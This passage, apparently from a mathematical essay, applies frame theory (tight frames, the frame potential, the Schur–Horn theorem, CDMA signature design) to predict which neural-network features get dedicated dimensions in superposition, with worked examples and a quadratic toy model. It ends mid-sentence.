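Building a frame one vector at a time gives a list of eigenvalues at each step, those of the frame operator of the vectors so far. Each new vector increases the sum of the eigenvalues by its squared norm. Consecutive lists also interlace, meaning that each eigenvalue stays the same or rises, but never past the old value of the next larger one. Cahill and colleagues call a sequence of lists eigensteps if it obeys both rules, starts at zero and ends at the desired eigenvalues. These sequences are exactly the ones that frames with those eigenvalues produce.

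To get the vectors back, suppose the eigenvalues change from β_1, …, β_d to γ_1, …, γ_d and the β's are distinct. The squared component of the new vector along the m-th old eigenvector is then

−[(β_m − γ_1)…(β_m − γ_d)] / [the product of (β_m − β_k) over all k other than m].

The formula leaves only the signs of the components to choose. When an eigenvalue repeats, the formula gives the squared length of the component in that eigenspace, but we must also choose the component's direction there.

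For squared norms 5, 4 and 3 in the plane, the rules force the lists (5, 0), (6, 3) and (6, 6). Five unit vectors in three dimensions leave more room:

| Vectors so far | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 2 − y, y, 0 |
| 3 | 5/3, 4/3 − x, x |
| 4 | 5/3, 5/3, 2/3 |
| 5 | 5/3, 5/3, 5/3 |

Interlacing restricts (x, y) to a five-sided region with corners (0, 1/3), (1/3, 1/3), (2/3, 2/3), (1/3, 1) and (0, 2/3). Different points of the region give frames that no rotation can turn into one another. Two unit vectors give eigenvalues of 1 plus and minus the size of their overlap, and y is the smaller eigenvalue for the first two vectors. These vectors are perpendicular at y = 1, and their overlap has size 2/3 at y = 1/3.

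### Counting the free parameters

The number of free parameters follows from subtracting conditions from unknowns.

- W has dn entries.
- Tightness imposes d(d + 1)/2 equations, one for each entry of F on or above the diagonal.
- The norms impose n equations, but one is redundant because the trace of F already fixes their sum. That leaves n − 1.
- Rotations of the space account for d(d − 1)/2 parameters that don't change the geometry.

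What remains is

dn − d(d + 1)/2 − (n − 1) − d(d − 1)/2 = (d − 1)(n − d − 1).

Cahill and colleagues quote the same number for unit vectors. It is 0 for three vectors in the plane, 2 for five in the plane and 8 for eight in three dimensions. For 128,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, roughly the sizes in Llama 3 8B, it is about 507 million, compared with 524 million entries in W.

The count assumes that the equations are independent, which can fail when a frame splits into blocks. For example, the count gives one free parameter for squared norms 3, 1, 1 and 1 in the plane, but only one tight frame has these norms.

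The norms of a tight frame don't always fix its angles, even in small cases. Elhage and colleagues found regular pentagons and square antiprisms in networks trained on equally important features. The pentagon is a tight frame of five unit vectors in the plane. Three unit vectors 120 degrees apart, together with any perpendicular pair of unit vectors, also form a tight frame, because their frame operators are 3/2 and 1 times the identity and add up to 5/2 times the identity. The frame stays tight if we rotate the pair to any angle relative to the other three.

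The eight corners of a cube, scaled to unit length, form a tight frame in three dimensions with A = 8/3. The frame stays tight if the top face rotates about the vertical axis by any angle while the bottom face stays fixed, because the corners of a square cover all horizontal directions equally however the square is turned. A rotation of 45 degrees turns the cube into a square antiprism of the same height.

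So norms and tightness don't determine the pentagon or the antiprism. Something else in the training objective must, and the ReLU is a plausible candidate because it removes negative overlaps. In both the cube and the antiprism, the squares of each corner's overlaps with the other seven add up to 5/3. The squares of just the positive overlaps add up to 1/3 in the cube and about 0.26 in the antiprism.

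The norms of a tight frame fix its capacities, and so determine which features have a dedicated dimension. The remaining freedom in the angles affects which features interfere with each other, and therefore which ones someone editing the activations would disturb by accident.

### A limit on each angle

The norms do put a ceiling on every overlap. Divide W by √A, so that its d rows are orthonormal, and add n − d rows to complete an n-by-n orthogonal matrix. Multiply the added rows by √A and let v_i be their i-th column. Casazza and Woodland call these vectors the Naimark complement of the frame. The columns of the full matrix are orthogonal and have squared norm A, so v_i has squared norm A − a_i, and v_i·v_j = −w_i·w_j. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

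(w_i·w_j)² ≤ (A − a_i)(A − a_j).

Dividing this by a_ia_j shows that the squared cosine of the angle between w_i and w_j is at most (1/C_i − 1)(1/C_j − 1), where C_i and C_j are capacities.

If n = d + 1, each v_i is a single number and the inequality becomes an equality, so the norms fix every overlap up to sign. For squared norms 5, 4 and 3 with A = 6, the differences A − a_i are 1, 2 and 3, and the squared overlaps are 1 × 2, 1 × 3 and 2 × 3, as found above.

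With more vectors, the limit is useful mainly for features that almost have their own dimension. If the squared norms in the plane are 2.9, 1, 1 and 1, the long vector must make an angle of at least 79 degrees with the line through each of the others. For two features with capacities of 1/2 or less, the limit is 1 or more, so it excludes no angle, and the two may even be parallel.

### Tightness and coherence

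A tight frame can contain parallel vectors. For example, two copies of an orthonormal basis form a tight frame in which every vector has a duplicate.

The rotation method often produces such vectors, because splitting a column with an empty one leaves both halves on the same line. In the frame that Feng and colleagues print for their six norms, the fifth vector is √2 times the sixth. The inner product with w_6 is √2 when only feature 5 is present and 1 when only feature 6 is present, so any threshold low enough to detect feature 6 also mistakes feature 5 for it.

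Coherence measures this danger. For unit vectors it is the largest overlap in absolute value, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues give its lowest possible value, the Welch–Rankin bound:

√[(n − d) / (d(n − 1))].

A set of unit vectors attains the bound exactly when it is an equiangular tight frame, meaning a tight frame in which all overlaps have the same size. The triangle is one, with coherence 1/2. Five unit vectors in the plane can't attain the bound, which is about 0.61, and the regular pentagon has coherence 0.81.

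In a tight frame, the squared overlaps of w_i with all the other vectors add up to a_i(A − a_i), but coherence depends on how that total is distributed. For 1,024 unit vectors in 512 dimensions, the total is 1. A single duplicate of w_i can account for all of it. If it were spread evenly over the other 1,023 vectors, each overlap would be only about 0.03.

### When a ReLU can recover the features

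Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove how many features can be active at once before interference prevents recovery. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the network computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), as in the model of Elhage and colleagues. Recovery succeeds if the output is positive for exactly the active features, which is less demanding than reconstructing their values. The theorems take W as given, so they don't establish whether training would produce it.

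In the random version, each feature is present independently with the same probability p. The offset b_i subtracts the expected interference and half of a_i, which puts the threshold midway between "absent" and "present". Recovery then succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if

p ≤ (1/λ)·[α/(8 ln(2n/ε)) − μ/6],

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of F, α the smallest squared norm and μ the largest overlap in absolute value. For a tight frame of unit vectors, λ is n/d. If μ is also much smaller than 1/ln n, the expected number of active features can be of order d/log n.

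This theorem does cover unequal norms, but only through the shortest vector. In a tight frame λ = A, so α/λ is the smallest capacity, and one very short vector can make the guarantee worthless for all features. The proof contains something better. Before combining the features, it bounds the probability that feature i fails in a tight frame by

2·exp(−a_i / [8(pA + μ/6)]),

so features with longer vectors get a stronger guarantee. A second part of the theorem, which also controls the error in the values, requires unit norms.

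The worst-case version requires recovery of every set of up to k active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test for this that works for any W, whatever its norms. A suitable offset exists exactly when, for every feature i, the sum of its k largest positive overlaps and the absolute values of its k − 1 most negative overlaps is less than a_i. The offset has to separate the readings when feature i is absent from those when it is present. Up to k other features can raise the reading in the first case, and up to k − 1 others can lower it in the second.

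For equiangular tight frames with n > d + 1, the largest k is about 1/(2μ), which is of order √d. For vectors with independent Gaussian entries, the largest k is at least of order √(d/log n) with high probability. Both results are for vectors with equal or nearly equal norms.

The random theorem can allow fewer active features than the worst-case theorem because of its constants, even though d/log n grows faster than √d. Suppose 128,000 unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions formed a tight frame with the lowest conceivable coherence. For a 99% chance of recovery, the random theorem would allow about 19 active features on average. The worst-case theorem would allow any set of about 32 in an equiangular tight frame of about that size.

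The exact test also shows how much the signs of the overlaps matter. In the frame from the 3-4-5 triangle, the overlaps are about 2.45 between w_1 and w_2, −1.73 between w_1 and w_3, and 1.41 between w_2 and w_3. For k = 2, the sum for feature 1 is 2.45 + 1.73 = 4.18, which exceeds its squared norm of 3, so the network can recover only one active feature at a time. Replacing w_2 by −w_2 makes all three overlaps negative but leaves their sizes, the norms, the capacities and the frame operator unchanged. The largest sum for k = 2 is then 2.45, and the network can recover any two features.

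## Computing which vectors get their own direction when no tight frame exists

No tight frame in the plane has squared norms 3.1, 1, 1 and 1, because 3.1 exceeds the required frame bound of 3.05. Some arrangements of four vectors with these norms still overlap less than others. To find the one with the least overlap, we need a measure of overlap for the whole set.

### The frame potential

The frame potential is the sum of (w_i·w_j)² over all ordered pairs of vectors, including each vector paired with itself. Benedetto and Fickus introduced it in 2003 for unit vectors, and Massey and Ruiz (2007) later studied a family of similar measures in *Minimization of convex functionals over frame operators*. When the norms are fixed, the pairs of a vector with itself contribute a constant, a_1² + … + a_n², so minimizing the potential is the same as minimizing the total squared overlap between different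 vectors.

The "repulsion" in the frame potential pushes vectors towards right angles, whereas two electrons on a sphere move to opposite ends of it. Two vectors at an angle θ contribute 2a_ia_j cos²θ to the potential, and this term is smallest at 90 degrees and equally large at 0 and 180 degrees.

The potential depends only on the eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_d of the frame operator F. It is the sum of the squares of all entries of the Gram matrix, and for a symmetric matrix that equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Write T for the sum of all squared norms, a_1 + … + a_n. The eigenvalues also add up to T, so their average is T/d, and

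λ_1² + … + λ_d² = T²/d + (λ_1 − T/d)² + … + (λ_d − T/d)².

The potential is therefore at least T²/d, and it equals T²/d only if all the eigenvalues are equal, which means the frame is tight. Its maximum is T², which it reaches when all the vectors lie on one line.

For n unit vectors in d dimensions, the lower bound on the frame potential is n²/d. If there are fewer vectors than dimensions, they can't form a tight frame, and the minimum is n, which orthonormal vectors attain. *Preconditioning techniques in frame theory and probabilistic frames* (2015) combines the two cases in Benedetto and Fickus's formula, (n/d)·max(n, d), and credits Casazza, Fickus, Kovačević, Leon and Tremain with removing the unit-length requirement.

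### The longest vectors get their own axes

When the fundamental frame inequality fails, no arrangement has a potential as low as T²/d. Casazza and colleagues described the arrangements with the least potential when there are at least as many vectors as dimensions. In every such arrangement, some number r of the longest vectors are orthogonal to each other and to all the rest, and the remaining n − r form a tight frame for the remaining d − r dimensions. If the inequality holds, r is 0 and the whole set is tight.

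The longest vector, w_1, contributes a_1 to the coverage in its own direction. If a_1 is already more than the average T/d, anything the other vectors add in that direction makes the coverage more uneven, so the most even arrangement has them all perpendicular to w_1.

The following procedure finds r:

1. Sort the squared norms from largest to smallest.
2. Divide their sum by the number of dimensions.
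3. If the largest squared norm is at most this average, stop. The vectors still on the list form a tight frame, and the average is its frame bound A.
4. Otherwise, give the longest vector a direction of its own, take it off the list, reduce the number of dimensions by one, and return to step 2.

This takes at most d − 1 removals, because when only one dimension is left, the average is the sum of the remaining squared norms, and no single one can exceed that sum. Massey and Ruiz, following Casazza and colleagues, call r the "d-irregularity" of the list. They define it as the largest j below d for which (d − j)a_j > a_{j+1} + … + a_n, which rearranges to the condition in step 4.

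Each removal lowers the average squared norm per dimension, because it removes one dimension and a vector whose squared norm is above the average. So any vector whose squared norm exceeds the original average T/d gets its own direction. A vector whose squared norm does not exceed T/d can also get its own direction, as the second example below shows.

### Squared norms 9, 3, 2, 2 and 2

These norms total 18, which averages 6 per dimension in three dimensions. The largest, 9, exceeds this average, so the longest vector gets its own direction. The other four total 9, which averages 4.5 per dimension in the remaining two. The largest of them, 3, is below 4.5, so the procedure stops with r = 1 and A = 4.5.

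One arrangement with the least potential is

(3, 0, 0), (0, √3, 0), (0, 0, √2), (0, √3/2, √5/2) and (0, √3/2, −√5/2).

The squared second coordinates add up to 3 + 3/4 + 3/4 = 4.5, the squared third coordinates add up to 2 + 5/4 + 5/4 = 4.5, and the cross terms cancel. The eigenvalues of F are 9, 4.5 and 4.5.

The longest vector has capacity 1. The other four form a block, so the rule for tight frames applies within it, with A = 4.5. One of the four has capacity 3/4.5 ≈ 0.667, and the other three each have capacity 2/4.5 ≈ 0.444. All five capacities add up to 3.

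The frame potential is 81 + 20.25 + 20.25 = 121.5. A tight frame would have a potential of 18²/3 = 108, but none exists with these norms. If the vector with squared norm 3 also had its own axis, the three shortest vectors would have to share a single line. The eigenvalues would then be 9, 6 and 3, and the potential would rise to 126.

The angles inside the block are not unique, because four vectors in the plane still have one free parameter once their norms are fixed and they form a tight frame. The theorem therefore determines their capacities but not which of them overlap most.

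### Squared norms 10, 5, 1, 1 and 1

The total is again 18 and the dimension is again 3, but this time the procedure removes two vectors:

| Dimensions left | Squared norms left | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 10 is too large; remove it |
| 2 | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 5 is too large; remove it |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 is small enough; stop |

The vector with squared norm 5 starts below the average, T/d = 6, so comparing every vector with T/d only once would suggest that it shares a dimension. After the longest vector has taken a dimension, the average falls to 4, so the vector with squared norm 5 needs its own dimension too. The three shortest vectors end up on one line, each pointing in either direction along it.

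The capacities are 1, 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The potential is 100 + 25 + 9 = 134, well above the 108 that a tight frame would have.

### The procedure as one equation

The number A is also the solution of

min(a_1/A, 1) + … + min(a_n/A, 1) = d.

Each term is the capacity of one feature. A vector whose squared norm is at least A contributes a full dimension, and any other vector contributes its squared norm divided by A. For squared norms of 10, 5, 1, 1 and 1, A = 6 gives 1 + 5/6 + 3/6 ≈ 2.33, which is less than 3, so A must be smaller. At A = 3 the sum is 1 + 1 + 3/3 = 3.

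If n is greater than d, there is exactly one solution. The left-hand side equals n when A is at most the smallest squared norm. Beyond that point it falls steadily towards zero, so it passes through d once. A feature then has a dedicated dimension exactly when a_i ≥ A. (If a_i = A, the procedure leaves the vector in the tight frame, but its capacity there is 1, so it is orthogonal to all the others anyway.)

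A vector no longer needs a squared norm of exactly A to get its own dimension. For example, if four vectors in the plane have squared norms a_1, 1, 1 and 1, then A is 3 and the long vector has its own axis whenever a_1 is at least 3. Its capacity rises continuously to 1 as a_1 increases to 3, and remains 1 for larger a_1.

The threshold depends on all the features, so adding features can make an existing one lose its own dimension. In the first example, the vector with squared norm 9 keeps its own direction if we add nine unit vectors, which bring the total to 27 and A to 9. Adding a tenth raises A to about 9.33, so the long vector's capacity falls to about 0.96 and it has to overlap with at least one other vector.

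For long lists, the result depends strongly on how unevenly the norms are spread. If 1,000 features in 100 dimensions have squared norms 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/1000, then A is about 0.0486. The first 20 features get a dimension each, and the other 980 share the remaining 80. Feature 21 has a capacity of 0.98, while feature 1,000 has a capacity of 0.02. If the squared norms instead fall off as 1, 1/√2, 1/√3, …, 1/√1000, only the first two features get their own dimensions, and if all the norms are equal, none do.

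Dividing both sides of the equation by n shows that the average of min(a_i/A, 1) equals d/n. The fraction of features with dedicated dimensions therefore depends only on the distribution of the squared norms and on the ratio of dimensions to features. Massey and Ruiz prove a version of this for lists in which every norm occurs the same number of times.

### Proof by finding the flattest spectrum

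The norms limit the possible frame operators. By the Schur–Horn theorem, vectors with squared norms a_1 ≥ … ≥ a_n and eigenvalues λ_1 ≥ … ≥ λ_d exist exactly when the eigenvalues majorize the squared norms. The proof, which follows Massey and Ruiz, looks for the flattest list of eigenvalues that satisfies this. The candidate is

v = (a_1, …, a_r, A, …, A),

with A repeated d − r times. The procedure guarantees that a_r > A ≥ a_{r+1}, so this list is in decreasing order.

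The list v is possible because its first r partial sums equal those of the squared norms, each later entry is A, which is at least as large as the corresponding squared norm, and the two lists have the same total.

Every other possible list λ majorizes v. For k up to r, the k largest eigenvalues add up to at least a_1 + … + a_k, which is the corresponding partial sum of v. For larger k, suppose that the first r eigenvalues exceed a_1 + … + a_r by an amount e, which is at least zero. The other d − r eigenvalues then add up to (d − r)A − e. The largest k − r of them make up at least their proportional share of this, so

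λ_1 + … + λ_k ≥ a_1 + … + a_r + e + (k − r)A − e(k − r)/(d − r).

The last term subtracts at most e, so the right-hand side is at least a_1 + … + a_r + (k − r)A, which is the k-th partial sum of v.

It remains to show that a flatter list has a smaller sum of squares. Let D_k be the amount by which the first k eigenvalues exceed the first k entries of v. We have just seen that no D_k is negative, and D_d is zero because the totals agree. Since λ_k² − v_k² = 2v_k(λ_k − v_k) + (λ_k − v_k)², summing over k and regrouping the first part gives

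potential of λ − potential of v = 2[(v_1 − v_2)D_1 + … + (v_{d−1} − v_d)D_{d−1}] + the sum of (λ_k − v_k)².

Every term on the right is at least zero, and all of them are zero only if λ = v, so v is the only list of eigenvalues with the least potential. The potential of any other list is higher by at least the squared distance between that list and v. In the first example, the eigenvalues 9, 6 and 3 differ from 9, 4.5 and 4.5 by 0, 1.5 and 1.5. The squared distance is therefore 4.5, which is exactly the difference between the two potentials, 126 and 121.5.

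The eigenvalues also determine the geometry. If r is at least 1, the largest eigenvalue is a_1, so w_1ᵀFw_1 is at most a_1². As in the proof of the fundamental frame inequality, w_1 must then be orthogonal to the other vectors. Removing w_1 and its direction leaves the same problem with one fewer vector and one fewer dimension. After r rounds, F is A times the identity on the remaining subspace, so the remaining vectors form a tight frame there.

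To build such an arrangement, we put each of the r longest vectors on its own axis. The other vectors pass the test for a tight frame in d − r dimensions, so we use the rotation method to arrange them in the remaining dimensions.

### Other measures of unevenness

The squares play no special role in this argument. Replace λ² with any convex function f, one whose graph bends upwards or is straight. The graph of f lies above its tangent at v_k, and the slopes of these tangents decrease along with the entries of v, so the same regrouping shows that

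f(λ_1) + … + f(λ_d) ≥ f(a_1) + … + f(a_r) + (d − r)f(A).

Massey and Ruiz prove this bound and show that only the arrangements described above attain it when f is strictly convex. These arrangements therefore maximize the von Neumann entropy, −(λ_1 ln λ_1 + … + λ_d ln λ_d), when the eigenvalues add up to 1.

Suppose someone measures the inner product of an unknown vector with every w_i, with independent errors of equal variance, and estimates the vector by least squares. The expected squared error is proportional to 1/λ_1 + … + 1/λ_d. This sum is about 0.56 for the eigenvalues 9, 4.5 and 4.5, and about 0.61 for 9, 6 and 3. *Optimal frame completions with prescribed norms for majorization* (Massey, Ruiz and Stojanoff, 2013) includes this sum by treating 1/0 as infinite.

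Fickus and colleagues point out that the flattest list minimizes the largest eigenvalue and maximizes the smallest, so it has the lowest condition number, which is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. In the same comparison, the condition number is 2 for the best arrangement and 3 for the alternative.

So anyone who accepts that F should be as close as possible to a multiple of the identity doesn't need to justify using the frame potential in particular. But this agreement covers only measures that depend solely on the eigenvalues of F. Coherence, the largest overlap between any two unit vectors, doesn't, and neither does a total that weights some features' overlaps more than others'.

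Massey, Ruiz and Stojanoff, and also Fickus and colleagues, give algorithms for adding vectors with prescribed norms to a set of vectors that can't move. Again, one list of eigenvalues is best for every convex function. The fixed vectors can make the best result much worse. Suppose two unit vectors in the plane are fixed on the horizontal axis, and we add a third. The largest eigenvalue is at least 2 wherever we put it, so the best choice is the vertical axis, which gives eigenvalues 2 and 1. If all three could move, they could form a tight frame with eigenvalues 3/2 and 3/2. *Tight frame completions with prescribed norms* shows that any starting set can be completed to a tight frame with finitely many new vectors if the squared norms of the available new vectors add up to infinity.

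### Local minimizers

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, so it could stop at an arrangement that no small change improves, even if a very different one is better. This can't happen for the frame potential with fixed norms, because Casazza and colleagues proved that every local minimizer is also a global one.

The proof uses the gradient of the potential with respect to w_i, which is 4Fw_i. Because the length of w_i is fixed, w_i can only move perpendicular to itself. At a local minimum, Fw_i therefore has no component perpendicular to w_i, so it is a multiple of w_i. Every vector is then an eigenvector of F, and vectors with different eigenvalues are orthogonal. Grouping the vectors by eigenvalue splits the set into orthogonal blocks, each of which is a tight frame for the subspace it spans.

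Many arrangements satisfy this condition without being minima. One is the arrangement from before with three unit vectors in the plane, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), where the horizontal axis has eigenvalue 1 and the vertical axis has eigenvalue 2. If the opposite pair tilts towards the right by an angle t, its vectors become (sin t, cos t) and (sin t, −cos t). With s = sin²t, the potential is

(1 + 2s)² + (2 − 2s)² = 5 − 4s + 8s².

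The frame potential falls as soon as the pair starts to tilt and reaches its minimum of 4.5 at t = 30 degrees, where the frame is tight. The original arrangement is a saddle point, so gradient descent can slow down near it, but a small push in the right direction gets the descent moving again.

The opposite pair could tilt because its two vectors are linearly dependent and share the axis with the larger eigenvalue. Massey, Ruiz and Stojanoff prove that such an arrangement can always be improved, so at a local minimum only the block with the smallest frame bound can contain linearly dependent vectors. The vectors in every other block are linearly independent, and a linearly independent tight frame is a set of orthogonal vectors of equal length. Each of those vectors therefore has its own direction, so the theorem's arrangement is the only one possible at a local minimum.

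Their proof works for every strictly convex function. In 2007, Massey and Ruiz had proved the result only for sets that don't split into orthogonal groups. They left the general case open except for the frame potential.

### Oversized users in radio

Radio engineers found the same arrangement before frame theorists did. In a CDMA system, each user transmits with a signature, which is a vector of N numbers. Each user also has a power limit, which corresponds to a squared norm. The engineers wanted to choose signatures that maximize the total rate at which users can send information.

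Others had already solved the case where all users have equal power. Viswanath and Anantharam solved the general case in *Optimal sequences and sum capacity of synchronous CDMA systems* (1999) and gave a simple recursive algorithm for building the signatures. A user is "oversized" if their power is too large relative to the others', by the same test as in step 4 above. Oversized users get signatures orthogonal to everyone else's, and the remaining users share the rest of the space evenly.

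The two problems have the same solution because the total rate is proportional to the sum of ln(1 + λ_k/σ²) over the N eigenvalues, where σ² is the noise power. The logarithm is concave, so the flattest possible spectrum gives the highest rate.

*The Size of Optimal Sequence Sets for Synchronous CDMA Systems* (Sundaresan and Padakandla, 2006) shows that at most 2N − 1 different sequences are needed to achieve the best total rate, however many users there are. If L of the users are oversized, at most 2N − L − 1 are needed. Any remaining users can reuse these sequences.

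Minimizing the frame potential doesn't guarantee that a network can easily separate its features. In the example with squared norms 1, 1/2, …, 1/1000 in 100 dimensions, the 20 oversized features each get their own line. The other 980 could share 159 lines, about six to a line, so 179 lines are enough for all 1,000 features to reach the minimum frame potential. A radio receiver can decode all its users jointly, but a network that reads each feature with a single inner product can't easily separate two features on the same line.

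### What the theorem assumes

The theorem takes the norms as given, and these fixed norms produce the dedicated dimensions. If only the total T is fixed, Massey and Ruiz show that every minimizer is a tight frame. In the first example, we could reduce the longest vector's squared norm from 9 to 6 and scale the others up in proportion, to 4, 8/3, 8/3 and 8/3, without changing any directions. The total is still 18 and the capacities are still 1, 0.667 and three times 0.444, but the frame is now tight and the potential is 108. The original potential was 13.5 higher only because the squared norms were not proportional to the capacities.

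Training can change the vectors' norms, so to make a prediction from the theorem, we need an objective that determines them. The frame potential alone can't do this, because it is lowest when every vector is zero.

The frame potential also squares every overlap, so an overlap of −1/2 adds as much to the potential as one of +1/2. Tilting the opposite pair to the right produced a tight frame in which (1, 0) has an overlap of +1/2 with each of the other two vectors. If the pair had tilted to the left, both overlaps would have been −1/2, and the three vectors would have formed the triangle with angles of 120 degrees. The potential is 4.5 either way. The signs do matter in the ReLU networks of Elhage and colleagues, where the triangle perfectly reconstructs inputs with one active feature. With the same offsets, the other frame doesn't, because activating the first feature also produces positive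 outputs for the other two.

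## Getting norms from importance and sparsity: the quadratic model

To predict before training which features will get their own dimension, we need a rule for calculating the norm of each feature's vector from the feature's importance and sparsity. Scherlis and colleagues studied a small network for which we can derive this rule exactly, because part of the network's loss is the frame potential.

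### The network and its task

The network receives n feature values x_1, …, x_n and has to compute a single number,

y = v_1x_1² + … + v_nx_n².

The positive coefficient v_i is the importance of feature i. It measures how strongly the feature affects the correct answer.

The network multiplies the inputs by W, squares each of the d resulting numbers, adds the squares and then adds an offset b. Its output is therefore ‖Wx‖² + b. Multiplied out, this is

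a_1x_1² + … + a_nx_n² + b + the sum of (w_i·w_j)x_ix_j over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j.

A perfect network would have a_i = v_i for every feature and all its vectors at right angles, so that the cross terms vanish. With more features than dimensions, a network can't have both. Shorter vectors produce smaller cross terms, but they also make the network underestimate the coefficients.

### The expected loss

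Suppose the features x_i are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and the same fourth moment k, the average of x_i⁴. With this mean and variance, k is the kurtosis, which is high when most of the variance comes from rare, large values. A normal distribution has k = 3, and k is never below 1.

The network's error is the sum of (a_i − v_i)x_i² over all features, plus the cross terms and b. The best offset makes the average error zero, so the expected squared error is the variance of the rest. Each x_i² has variance k − 1. Each product x_ix_j has variance 1 and appears with coefficient 2(w_i·w_j), because the pair occurs in both orders. It therefore contributes 4(w_i·w_j)², or 2(w_i·w_j)² for each order. All these terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to

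L = (k − 1)[(a_1 − v_1)² + … + (a_n − v_n)²] + 2 × the sum of (w_i·w_j)² over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j.

This requires the features to be independent. If they were only uncorrelated, x_i² and x_j² could still be correlated, which would add terms to the loss.

Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2019), in *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function*, derived an equivalent formula for networks without an offset. Let E be the difference between the Gram matrix WᵀW and the diagonal matrix of importances. With unit variance, their loss is

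(trace of E)² + 2 × (the sum of all squared entries of E) + (k − 3) × (the sum of its squared diagonal entries).

An offset removes the first term, which leaves L. The last term explains why a kurtosis of 3 will be a dividing line. At k = 3 the term vanishes, and all entries of E count equally. Above 3, a wrong norm adds more to the loss than an equally large off-diagonal entry, so accepting some overlap to get the norms right can lower the loss. Below 3, a wrong norm adds less than an equally large off-diagonal entry.

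The second part of L is twice the frame potential, except for the terms that pair a vector with itself, which depend only on the norms. So at every kurtosis, the directions of the best W must minimize the frame potential for its norms. If we knew those norms, the splitting procedure for the frame potential would identify the dedicated features exactly, so we still need to find the norms from v_i and k.

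### Sparsity raises the kurtosis

Suppose a feature is present with probability p. When present, it takes a random value z with mean 0, and otherwise it is 0. To keep the overall variance at 1, z must have variance 1/p. The fourth moment is then

k = (kurtosis of z) / p,

so halving the probability that a feature is present doubles its kurtosis. If z is uniformly distributed on an interval centred on zero, its kurtosis is 9/5. In that case k is 3 at p = 0.6, 10 at p = 0.18 and 100 at p = 0.018.

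As features become sparser, the factor k − 1 increases the loss from wrong norms, while the loss from overlap stays the same. An error in a feature's coefficient affects every input where the feature is present, and sparser features have larger values when present. A cross term matters only when two features are present together, which becomes rare quickly enough to offset their larger values.

### The best norms and capacities

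By the definition of capacity, the squared overlaps of w_i with all vectors, including itself, add up to a_i²/C_i. Subtracting a_i² leaves the overlaps with other features, so

L = the sum over all features of (k − 1)(a_i − v_i)² + 2a_i²(1/C_i − 1).

An ignored feature contributes (k − 1)v_i² to the loss, which now depends only on norms and capacities. Scherlis and colleagues minimized the loss by treating these as free variables, requiring only that each capacity lie between 0 and 1 and that the capacities sum to at most d. They then checked that vectors with the resulting norms and capacities exist.

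For a fixed capacity, setting the derivative with respect to a_i to zero gives

a_i = (k − 1)v_iC_i / [(k − 3)C_i + 2].

With a capacity of 1 the best squared norm is exactly v_i, and with less capacity it is smaller.

The next step is to divide up the d dimensions. A small increase in C_i lowers the loss at the rate 2(a_i/C_i)². (The norm also changes, but it is already at its best value, so this has no first-order effect.) From the formula for a_i,

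a_i/C_i = (k − 1)v_i / [(k − 3)C_i + 2].

If k is above 3, this ratio falls as C_i increases, so each further increase in a feature's capacity lowers the loss by less. In the best division, extra capacity must lower the loss at the same rate for all features that share dimensions, because otherwise moving a little capacity from one to another would lower the loss. So a_i/C_i is the same number, λ, for all of them.

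The relation a_i = λC_i also holds in a tight frame with frame bound λ. Ivanov and colleagues show that, for any weight matrix, a_i/C_i equals w_iᵀFw_i/a_i, which is an average of the eigenvalues of F weighted by how much of w_i lies along each eigenvector. In the best arrangement, this average is λ for every sharing feature.

Solving for the capacity gives

C_i = [(k − 1)v_i/λ − 2] / (k − 3).

If this is negative, the capacity is 0, and if it exceeds 1, the capacity is 1. The value of λ follows from the requirement that the capacities add up to d. There are three cases:

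- If v_i is at least λ, the feature has a dedicated dimension and a_i = v_i.
- If v_i is between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, it shares dimensions and a_i = v_i − 2(λ − v_i)/(k − 3).
- If v_i is at most 2λ/(k − 1), the network ignores it and a_i = 0.

The loss doesn't determine the angles within the shared subspace, because any tight frame with the right norms gives the same value. For six equally important features in three dimensions, three perpendicular pairs of opposite vectors have the same loss as six vectors along the axes through the corners of an icosahedron. Shi and colleagues write that this objective favours one large block where ReLU networks form smaller shapes. When importances differ, the objective probably favours one block because the capacities in a smaller block must add up to a whole number, which rarely happens by chance.

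### Vectors with these norms exist

Frame theory shows that the solution is possible. Each dedicated vector goes on its own axis. The sharing features have squared norms λC_i, all below λ, and their capacities add up to the number of remaining dimensions. Their squared norms therefore add up to λ times that number, so the fundamental frame inequality holds and a tight frame with bound λ exists in those dimensions.

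Scherlis and colleagues did not use this theorem, and they cite no work on frames. Their proof reduces the number of features one at a time. If two capacities add up to at most 1, they merge the two features, and a rotation can later split them again. If every two capacities add up to more than 1, they replace each C_i by 1 − C_i, which amounts to taking the Naimark complement. Any two capacities then add up to less than 1, so they can merge two features.

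In a 2026 paper, Ivanitskiy and colleagues identify the "semiorthogonal" matrices of the earlier paper as tight frames.

### Very sparse features

As k increases, the correction 2(λ − v_i)/(k − 3) shrinks to zero, so the squared norms approach the importances. The capacity of each feature approaches v_i/λ or 1, whichever is smaller, and the condition on λ becomes

min(v_1/λ, 1) + … + min(v_n/λ, 1) = d.

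This is the equation for A from the splitting procedure, with importances in place of squared norms. For very sparse features, we can therefore apply Casazza and colleagues' theorem to the importances before training. A feature gets a dedicated dimension exactly when its importance is at least A.

If the largest importance is below the sum of all importances divided by d, no feature gets its own dimension. *On the minimizers of the fusion frame potential* (2016) extends this inequality from vectors to weighted subspaces.

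At finite kurtosis the rule errs in only one direction. The capacity of a sharing feature can also be written as

C_i = v_i/λ − 2(1 − v_i/λ)/(k − 3).

For the same λ, this is less than the v_i/λ that frame theory would give. The capacities must still add up to d, so λ is smaller than A, and it rises towards A as the features become sparser. Every feature that is dedicated under the frame rule is therefore dedicated at any kurtosis, but when features are less sparse, others may also get their own dimensions.

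### One important feature among equals

Scherlis and colleagues work out the case in which one feature has importance V and the other n − 1 have importance 1. At the point where the first feature just gets its own dimension, V = λ and the others share d − 1 dimensions equally, with capacity (d − 1)/(n − 1) each. Substituting this capacity into the formula for a_i/C_i shows that the first feature has a dedicated dimension when

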